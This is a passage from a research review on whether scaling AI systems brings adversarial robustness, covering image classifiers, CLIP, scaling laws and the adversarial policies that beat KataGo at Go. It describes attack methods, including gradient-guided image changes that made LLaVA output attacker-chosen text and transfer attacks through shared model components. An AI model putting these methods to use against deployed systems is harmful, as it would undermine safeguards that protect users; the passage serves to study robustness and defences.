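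That side's case would be stronger if robust classifiers also categorized images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four robust classifiers and 1,008 images, each generated to make two of the classifiers confidently disagree. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels. On the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other people predicted those choices at least 85% of the time.

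Some of this follows from the design, because two classifiers that disagree can't both be right. But Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with human-like categories would still have scored above 85%. Another 17 robust classifiers, which the images had not targeted, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Larger or more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often.

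A model can therefore be robust to small changes without having human concepts. The result leaves open whether having them would make a model robust, as believers in scale hope.

Manipulation is a clearer case of human weakness. Gleave and colleagues point to cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Humans evolved among others who tried to deceive them, so they have had something like adversarial training as well as general intelligence, yet some still succumb. A believer in scale can reply that most people never join a cult and that future systems may understand manipulation far better than people do. That may be true, but the argument then depends on superhuman ability, and human behavior isn't evidence of how robust a superhuman system would be.

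### Difficult and impossible

Robustness may be achievable even if these arguments are correct. On the sphere task, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses the distances between points to make almost no errors, with or without an attacker, even with a modest amount of data. In many dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair of points separated by less than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated. A small change to a point doesn't alter this pattern. Standard networks and training had failed on this task, and solving it took a method designed for it.

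Perfect robustness is possible in some small domains. A program that searches every line of play in tic-tac-toe can't be beaten, and Gleave and colleagues would not be surprised by a poker program that limits how much it can lose to any opponent. They expect open-ended tasks to be much harder. A system doing those tasks might instead detect that someone is exploiting it and learn to stop them, but learning from an attacker's inputs gives the attacker some influence over what it learns.

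Tsipras and colleagues proved that a model cannot have 99% accuracy both with and without an attack, but only in a problem where no reliable feature predicts the answer that accurately. Someone who claims that real systems can never be robust would have to show that real tasks are like that problem.

Even solvable problems may take a long time to solve. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety measures need years of scrutiny as well as expert review, citing Kempe's published proof of the four colour theorem, which stood for years before anyone found the flaw. They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. A defence developed after those decisions may have to fit a design that makes it much less effective.

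## Whether handling unusual inputs well means withstanding an attacker

Image classifiers have become much better at recognising objects in blurred, badly lit or hand-drawn pictures. But a classifier can improve greatly on these and still fail on almost every picture that an attacker prepares for it. Blurred or hand-drawn pictures are examples of distribution shift, since nobody chose them to fool a particular classifier. Progress on them therefore doesn't show that larger systems are also becoming harder to attack, though believers in scale sometimes cite it as evidence of this.

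### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are usually more accurate under distribution shift too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new pictures from the same source as its training data and on pictures from a different source, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from new cameras. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the points for most shifts lay close to a straight line. Among 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected set of similar pictures, ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new set. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more pictures from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

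The pattern has exceptions. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that the more accurate models do worse after the shift.

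Because of this line, a classifier that does well on shifted pictures may simply be a more accurate classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a measure that allows for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose classifier A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while B scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts scores on the shifted pictures of 68% for A and 80% for B, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B has −4, even though B is more accurate on both sets.

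Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it helped only slightly. At best, it cut the accuracy drop on a re-collected ImageNet test set from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained nothing.

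A year later, OpenAI's CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures with captions, did far better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed this gain to the kind of pictures in the training data and ruled out their number as the explanation. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs, leaving out sketches, paintings and other renditions. This model was noticeably worse at recognising renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from having seen similar pictures in training.

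Some of the progress extends to new kinds of picture. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, and the best models generally matched or beat the best people. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on similar tests.

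### The same models under attack

CLIP can classify unusual images accurately and still fail against an attacker. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), the original model correctly labelled 74.9% of ImageNet pictures and 87.9% of ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255, it scored 0.0% on both. Adversarial training, using about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training, raised accuracy under the same attack to 52.4% on ImageNet and 61.6% on ImageNet-R, but lowered accuracy without an attack to 70.4% and 80.2%.

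The computer scientist Boaz Barak had observed the same contrast in plots comparing many classifiers. On natural shifts, models trained on more data tend to do better than their ordinary accuracy would predict, and CLIP does much better. Under attack, adversarial training and other targeted methods help far more, and most of the models trained on extra data do worse than predicted. Barak concluded that scale alone would not eliminate adversarial weakness.

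RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, keeps separate CIFAR-10 leaderboards for corrupted pictures and for pictures attacked within the usual limit of 8 steps. The corruptions are stock effects such as fog, blur and noise. Some classifiers appear on both lists:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Corrupted pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
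| Adversarial training (a 2021 entry) | 92.2% | 82.8% | 66.6% |
| Leader on corrupted pictures | 96.6% | 92.8% | not listed |
| Leader on attacked pictures | 93.7% | not listed | 73.7% |

The two leaders are 19 points apart, but the gap in the top row is larger. A model trained without any attention to robustness still scores 73.5% on corrupted pictures, but it scores 0% on attacked ones. The 93% is not a result of scale either, since the leading entries on the corruption list are modest networks that rank high because of special training methods.

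The 2021 entry also shows that adversarial training can help with corruptions, but it doesn't help with every shift. Among the classifiers Taori and colleagues tested, robustness to attack had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test set. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that earlier work had found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, but identifies conditions under which adversarial perturbations can improve robustness to distribution shift.

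People who expect scale to make AI robust can point to differences between newer models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), optimised changes to pictures lowered the accuracy of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, by up to 36 percentage points, but lowered Llama 3.2 Vision's by only about 10. The paper suggests that a larger training set may be one reason, but the two models also connect vision to language differently, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

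### A scaling law for unusual pictures

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the September 2025 paper whose trend with model size came up earlier, shows how easily a reader can mistake one kind of robustness for the other. It compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, and fitted this formula:

attack success rate (in %) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

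By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters fails on 34% of the altered pictures that it would otherwise get right, and a model with a billion fails on 21%. The rate is an average over six groups of tests:

| Test group | Where the pictures came from |
|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness |
| Geometric masks (two groups) | Fixed patterns of shapes laid over the picture |
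| Cut-out objects | The object pasted onto a black or noisy background |
| ImageNet-C | Stock blur, noise, weather and digital effects |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sketches and other renditions |

None of these tests optimises inputs against the model. The paper calls them black-box attacks, but a real black-box attacker could study the model's answers and adjust the next attempt. The paper leaves gradient-based attacks to future work. Its formula is therefore good evidence only that larger models cope better with unusual pictures.

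Even without a search, the failure rate with the worst mask can be much higher than the average. One version of CLIP failed on 18.5% of pictures on average but on 69.8% with the most damaging of the fixed masks. Two other versions had nearly equal averages, 24.0% and 24.3%, yet failed on 87.7% and 77.3% with that mask. The same mask was usually the worst for every model in a family, so an attacker who knew only the family could choose an effective mask.

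The paper's results also conflict with Barak's assumption that more data and a larger model have roughly the same effect. When the researchers varied them separately, a tenfold increase in parameters cut the failure rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data cut it by only 0.5. Evidence that more data doesn't protect against attack therefore leaves open whether a larger model would.

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of model size directly, using DINOv2, the family of vision models that did best in the 2025 comparison. The DINOv2 models differ in size but were all trained on the same 142 million pictures. Belousov and colleagues attacked versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters on the task of finding other photographs of the same place. Without an attack, the models scored between 84 and 89 out of 100. When the attacker could change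 each pixel value by up to 3 steps out of 255, all three scored below 1.6. The 2025 formula would predict a failure rate about 15 points lower for the largest of the three than for the smallest, but under a guided attack there was almost no difference between them. The paper did not test the largest DINOv2 model, which has over a billion parameters.

Size seemed to matter more once they added a defence. They rounded each colour value to one of three levels and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which disrupts an attacker's carefully designed pattern. Under their strongest attack, the three models then scored 72, 83 and 89. This fits the more modest claim that scale makes defences work better, but these attacks weren't adapted to the defence, so the scores may be too high. With a different defence and task, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation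 Models* (2025) found the opposite order, with the smallest DINOv2 model the most robust.

### Many tries and guided search

Making errors rarer helps less against an attacker than it seems, because the attacker can keep trying. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, and an attacker makes n independent random tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of success. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance falls to 9.5%. But the attacker can restore it to 63% by making 10,000 tries, which may take a computer only a few more minutes.

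The improvements from scale in the 2025 paper are much smaller than tenfold. If its failure rates applied to independent tries, increasing a model from 100 million to a billion parameters would raise the average number of tries an attacker needs from about three to about five.

A low failure rate protects a system when each attempt is expensive or risky for the attacker. If a service blocks a user after five suspicious inputs, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives that user only a 0.05% chance of causing a failure. The protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system that doesn't block repeated attempts.

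Real attackers also do much better than random tries, because they can use the result of each attempt to improve the next. As a simplified example, suppose that changing any one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by one step pushes the classifier one unit towards the wrong answer or one unit away from it, depending on whether the number goes up or down. If an attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the pushes cancel out, typically leaving a total of √3,072, or about 55 units. The gradient gives the right direction for every number, so an attacker who follows it gets all 3,072 units, about 55 times as much. Fewer than one random try in 50 million would achieve even a tenth of the gradient's total.

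The advantage grows with the number of values in the picture. It explains how a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail after a guided change too small to see. In a real network, the best directions shift as the picture changes, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

*Robust CLIP* tested such a search on LLaVA, which used CLIP to process pictures. The search looked for changes of at most 2 levels per pixel value that would make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell stocks. With 10,000 steps, it succeeded in all 150 attempts, which covered six sentences with 25 pictures each. With only 500 steps, it succeeded much less often, so a developer who stopped the test there would have thought the model safer than it was. After the researchers replaced CLIP with a version adversarially trained against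 changes of this size, the 10,000-step search failed every time.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the target. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are both built on CLIP, and pictures altered to confuse OpenFlamingo also cut LLaVA's score for describing pictures from 115.5 to 25.5. An attacker can therefore use a public model that shares a component with the target to work out how to alter a picture, then send the target only the finished version.

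### Users who are not attackers

Most people who use an AI system aren't trying to make it fail, so reducing ordinary errors is valuable even if it doesn't stop attackers. A classifier that processes a million photographs a day makes 1,000 mistakes if it fails on one in 1,000, and 100 if it fails on one in 10,000. An ecologist who uses it to count animals gets the full benefit of that improvement, because no one is altering the photographs to fool it. For this user, the 2025 scaling law is good news, and losing even a little ordinary accuracy to gain protection against attackers would not be worth it.

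*Robust CLIP* notes that most users won't give up ordinary performance for robustness, so there is reason to doubt that developers will provide it unprompted. This trade-off may become smaller. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that a version of CLIP trained adversarially from the start, on large and varied data, was far more robust than standard versions and about as accurate on ordinary pictures. This approach combines scale with dedicated work, and developers still have to decide to do both.

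The average error rate of a spam filter, or of a model that must refuse to help with weapons, is a poor guide to the harm its errors can cause. An attacker who finds one message that gets past the filter can send it a million times. The filter may still fail on only 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, but it now fails on nearly everything this attacker sends.

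## What the defeats of superhuman Go programs show

The defeats of programs that play the board game Go are harder for believers in scale to dismiss than the failures of many image classifiers, because those classifiers were never clearly better than people at their task. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and Go programs have become much stronger since. Yet in 2022 researchers found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in nearly every game. An amateur player then learned to do the same without a computer's help.

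### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it.

In the attack on KataGo, the opponent places a few stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of stones. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, as almost any amateur would. But its network rates such rings as nearly indestructible, so it plays elsewhere until it loses the whole ring and the game.

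### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

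The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo by hand to block this and trained a second adversary against the patched program. Gleave later recalled that the team considered cancelling this run but left it going on idle machines. The second adversary's win rate jumped a few days later.

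The second adversary found the ring attack. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which used 4,096 visits per move to the adversary's 600. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary was not a strong player, since it lost to amateurs who played normally.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, once after giving it nine free stones. With that advantage, a professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

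The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But when David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave ring positions to both programs and to a third, MiniGo, all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo does, so the weakness seems to come from something these programs share. Wu attributed the low win rates mainly to the adversary's training, which had fitted it to KataGo's tendencies. Another program may happen to choose a move that spoils the plan without detecting the danger.

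### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, only 0.08% of its practice games started from them, but within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against an updated network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, but new adversaries still beat the final version.

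The remaining defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which would fail for large groups. Gwern had also suspected convolutions. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78% of games to an adversary retrained to attack it, which again used a ring of stones. Gwern accepted that the guess about convolutions had been wrong.

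The transformer's error can depend on a single stone. On an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes transformer and convolutional designs. This network handles ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though Tseng and colleagues note that it is still vulnerable.

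The table shows the main results. Compute is the adversary's total training compute as a share of the attacked program's.

| Program attacked | Attack | Compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
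| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The transformer's figure is so high because its training was short and the adversary's compute total includes training the original attack. Retraining that attack took less compute than training the transformer.

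Some of these numbers differ from more widely quoted ones. Wang and colleagues estimated that the original adversary took 14% as much compute to train as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimated 10% because they accounted for the extra search in KataGo's later training games, which raised the estimate of KataGo's compute. Some sources quote 8%, but that figure is for an earlier stage of the adversary, which won 94% of games.

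Tseng and colleagues also write in their introduction that an adversary beat the nine-round defence 90% of the time with 26% as much compute. Their detailed results give that adversary a 59% win rate at 4,096 visits, so the 90% presumably refers to a program using less search. *Beyond the Board*, an earlier summary by Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), gives lower win rates against KataGo's own defence, 65% and 27%, because it covers the December 2023 network rather than the May 2024 one.

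### How much searching ahead helps

Search makes KataGo far stronger against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and gains 1,762 Elo points with 512 visits. By the usual Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 25,000 against the stronger version. The adversary won every game against the network without search, and still won 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

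Search helps less here because it relies on the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that capture it. Unlimited search would eventually find those moves, but real programs have limited time.

The benefit of more search also depends on the attack. In the gift attack, the damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after KataGo's mistake, so a somewhat deeper search finds it. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and a skilled attacker can delay the capture beyond the depth of the search. Raising the nine-round program's search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut one ring attack's win rate from 81% to 4%, but against the May 2024 network, 16 times as much search only cut the larger-ring attack's win rate from 75% to 56%.

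Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly extra search helps a program beat an adversary with how quickly it helps the program beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Each defended program needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy. Extra search therefore reduces the weakness, but much more slowly than it improves ordinary play.

### Whether Go is an easy case

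Tseng and colleagues give other reasons, besides the programs' strength, why Go should favour a defender. An attacker can only make legal moves. Go should also avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness that affects image classifiers, because the best way to play is also the hardest to exploit. The defenders knew which weakness to fix, and a player can easily teach a novice to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is so hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended tasks.

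In other ways, a Go program is unusually hard to defend. Attackers could train an adversary for as long as they liked against a program that never changed. A game lasts hundreds of moves, which gives the adversary many chances to steer it, and one large blunder decides the result. Many deployed systems would give an attacker fewer attempts.

The objection about small networks applies here too, since the 2022 network had 47 million parameters and the later KataGo networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked had 26 million or somewhat more. The transformer experiment provides a little evidence on whether size matters. The researchers trained the transformer in three stages, with networks of 8, 15 and 29 million parameters. As training went on, it became stronger but also more vulnerable to the ring attack. Its vulnerability dropped after each switch to a larger, newly started network, then quickly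 rose again.

But this is weak evidence against scale. The adversaries had trained against strong programs, and a weak one may escape their attack simply because it plays differently. The largest of the three networks was also less than four times the size of the smallest, so the results are a poor guide to networks a thousand times larger.

A different explanation is that KataGo rarely encounters rings in training. When it plays itself, both sides have the same blind spot, so neither attacks a ring and no game exposes the error. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, explained why adding such positions to the training corrects the error slowly. The network first learns to recognise the danger only a few moves before the capture. It needs many more rounds of training to recognise it earlier, while it can still save its stones.

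If KataGo is vulnerable because its training included too few examples of these attacks, more examples might fix the problem, but neither defence supplied many. Even after Wu added more ring positions, only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games started from them. In the nine-round experiment, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or 1.3% as many as its original training. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the retraining. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest ways to find attacks with less compute. Somebody would still have to collect those attacks deliberately, so this explanation supports the case for dedicated research.

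The networks did not generalise well from the examples they had. To a human player, the adversaries from the nine rounds all used the same trick, with small differences in the size and shape of the group of stones inside the ring. Someone who had learned to stop one could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn many of the variations separately.

The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. The original adversary needed about 1,200 GPU-days to win 94% of games at 4,096 visits. After 1,400 GPU-days, an adversary trained separately against the nine-round program was winning only 4% of games at that level and showed little sign of improving further. But attackers can build on earlier attacks. Retraining an older adversary to beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute that had gone into KataGo by then. Pelrine copied that attack by hand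 and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

The nine rounds also made KataGo a slightly weaker player. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended version. That small loss of strength would be acceptable if the defense made KataGo secure.

### Whether the programs were superhuman

Some people argue that a program which loses to an amateur's trick was never superhuman. This disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means. Wang and colleagues relied on ratings. They started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and used games between programs to estimate KataGo's strength. By this estimate, KataGo with 512 visits was more than 600 Elo points above the best human player.

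Ratings of this kind assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. The ring attack violates this assumption, since amateurs beat the adversarial program, that program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs don't usually beat professionals. A high rating therefore shows that a program does well against opponents like those it has already met.

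KataGo's lead in ordinary play may also be smaller than the ratings suggest. In 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo beat it two games to one after starting with two extra stones, apparently without using a trick of this kind. Three games with a head start are too few to establish this.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human-robust. A program meets it if there is no point at which an observer who knows everything about the game could consistently and intentionally get a much better result by handing the decision to a competent human. None of the programs they tested comes close, since an amateur who took over in time would stop the researchers' attacks virtually every time.

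If we reserve the word "superhuman" for programs that meet this standard, then "superhuman systems will be robust" is true by definition and not a prediction. The definition also doesn't solve the practical problem that users may not know a program has such a weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did.

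### Predictions that could fail

Gleave recalled that, before the work began, about half the people who commented thought such a weakness was extremely unlikely to be found. The other half thought it obviously existed and demonstrating it was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident. Gleave had expected weaknesses to exist but was unsure how hard they would be to find. After the work, Gleave had lower expectations of how much scale would improve robustness.

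In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter dismissed the ring attack as a curiosity that new training would almost certainly remove. Another replied that people who expect enough training to solve such problems should make predictions that researchers can test before superintelligent AI arrives. The second commenter added that in 2015, many of these people might have predicted that attacks like those on image classifiers would not work against vastly superhuman Go programs.

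Larger Go networks now make such a test possible. KataGo's website announced a very strong large network on 8 April 2026, with 40 blocks of 768 channels, compared with 18 blocks of 384 in the May 2024 network. Someone who expects size to bring robustness could predict that retraining the older attack to beat the new network most of the time will take far more than 293 GPU-days. The prediction would be wrong if a few hundred GPU-days were enough again. If the attack is much harder, the reason could be the ring positions in the network's training rather than its size, so a fair test would also need a network of the same size trained without those positions.

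## How robustness grows with compute in image classifiers

The Go experiments compared only a handful of programs, too few to show how robustness changes as systems grow. Image classifiers provide far more evidence, because researchers have attacked about a hundred of them under the same rules. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker has white-box access and may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

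Two studies have used these rules to measure how much extra computing power improves robustness. Both used adversarial training for every classifier, so they test the effect of scale added to dedicated robustness work rather than scale alone. Classifiers given only ordinary training would have almost no robustness to measure.

A fixed limit on the size of changes to a picture also makes mistakes in attacks easier to find. In 2024 researchers reported an attack that cut one defence's accuracy to almost zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* traced the result to a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the changes could exceed the limit and reach 160 steps. A stronger version of the defence, attacked within the limit, kept more than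 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Researchers couldn't run this check on a jailbreak, because jailbreaks have no size limit.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a defence's robustness. A 2024 method called MeanSparse seemed to raise the best classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the method lowered it to 73.1%.

### What ten times the compute buys

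Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network from 36 to 266 million parameters, and also changed the length of training, the number of attack steps and the loss function. Some runs had an extra million synthetic pictures. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by training compute, took the most robust classifier in each, and fitted

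robust accuracy = C × FLOPs^0.01

where C is a constant and FLOPs is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A classifier at 70% would therefore reach about 71.6%.

This estimate is rough because the exponent is rounded. Its unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the result between 70.8% and 72.5%. The runs also covered only two orders of magnitude of compute, and the best reached 60.14%, so a classifier at 70% is already outside the range of the data.

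Small differences in how researchers train a classifier can matter more than compute. Debenedetti and colleagues copied a published method that had reached 63.58% but got only 59.92%, and checking their code and settings didn't explain the gap. By their formula, closing it with compute alone would take nearly 400 times as much.

The formula was also a poor forecast. A year later, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 73.71%, using about 34 times as much compute as the largest of the 320 runs. Starting from 60%, the formula would have predicted about 62%. The newer classifier was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures instead of one million, and they came from a better generator. The two results are compatible, because Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that compute brought larger gains when they added synthetic pictures. But an exponent fitted to one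 training method is of little use for predicting the results of the next.

### A scaling law that includes the quality of the data

CIFAR-10 has far fewer training pictures than adversarial training can use. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore had image generators produce more, and measured the quality of the results by FID, a score of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. An FID of 0 means no measurable difference. From more than 230 training runs they fitted a formula for the loss, which can be written as

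L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term is a floor that depends only on the quality of the pictures. Poor pictures raise the floor and also reduce how much can be gained by adding more of them.

A second fit gives robust accuracy as roughly 1.26 − 0.75 L, where L is the loss. The best classifier had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, some of them repeated, with an FID of about 1.7. The first column below shows the formulas' results for this classifier, and the other columns show their results with more resources.

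| | Best classifier | Ten times the parameters and pictures | Unlimited parameters and pictures | Unlimited, with perfect pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited network size | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from limited number of pictures | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 74% | 78% | 84% | 90% |

The prediction for the best classifier is close to the 73.71% it achieved. The classifier in the second column would take a hundred times as much compute, because it has ten times as many parameters and processes ten times as many pictures, and its predicted score is about four points higher. By the same formula, perfect pictures would raise the score by about as much with no extra compute.

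Training the best classifier took over 10^21 operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is several hundred million times as much computation, and it would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The 90% ceiling is approximate because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. Another formula from the same researchers puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The 10^30 compute estimate applies to the present method, which can still be improved. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 71.59% against 70.69%. Earlier networks had been too large for the compute used to train them.

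### Pictures that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could come from a fault in the formula, or some of the attacked pictures might be impossible to label correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their research team the 2,629 altered test pictures that AutoAttack had used to fool their best classifier. The three members gave the original label to about 64% of these pictures and did much better on the unaltered versions.

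The other 7,371 pictures had not fooled the classifier. Assuming people would label all of those correctly, their average score on the full test is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers also gave the 2,629 pictures to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label, which left 727 invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look so much like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. A cat, for example, now looked like a bird. The rest had become too unclear to recognise.

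A classifier that scored 100% on this test would therefore have to call some pictures of birds cats. Its designers should not want that, so the benchmark would count as "unsolved" forever, even for a system that saw exactly as people do. Removing the invalid pictures gives a fairer comparison:

| | All pictures | Valid pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

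Both scores rise by about six points, so the classifier is still about 17 points behind people. The invalid pictures explain why nobody can reach 100%, but not why classifiers do worse.

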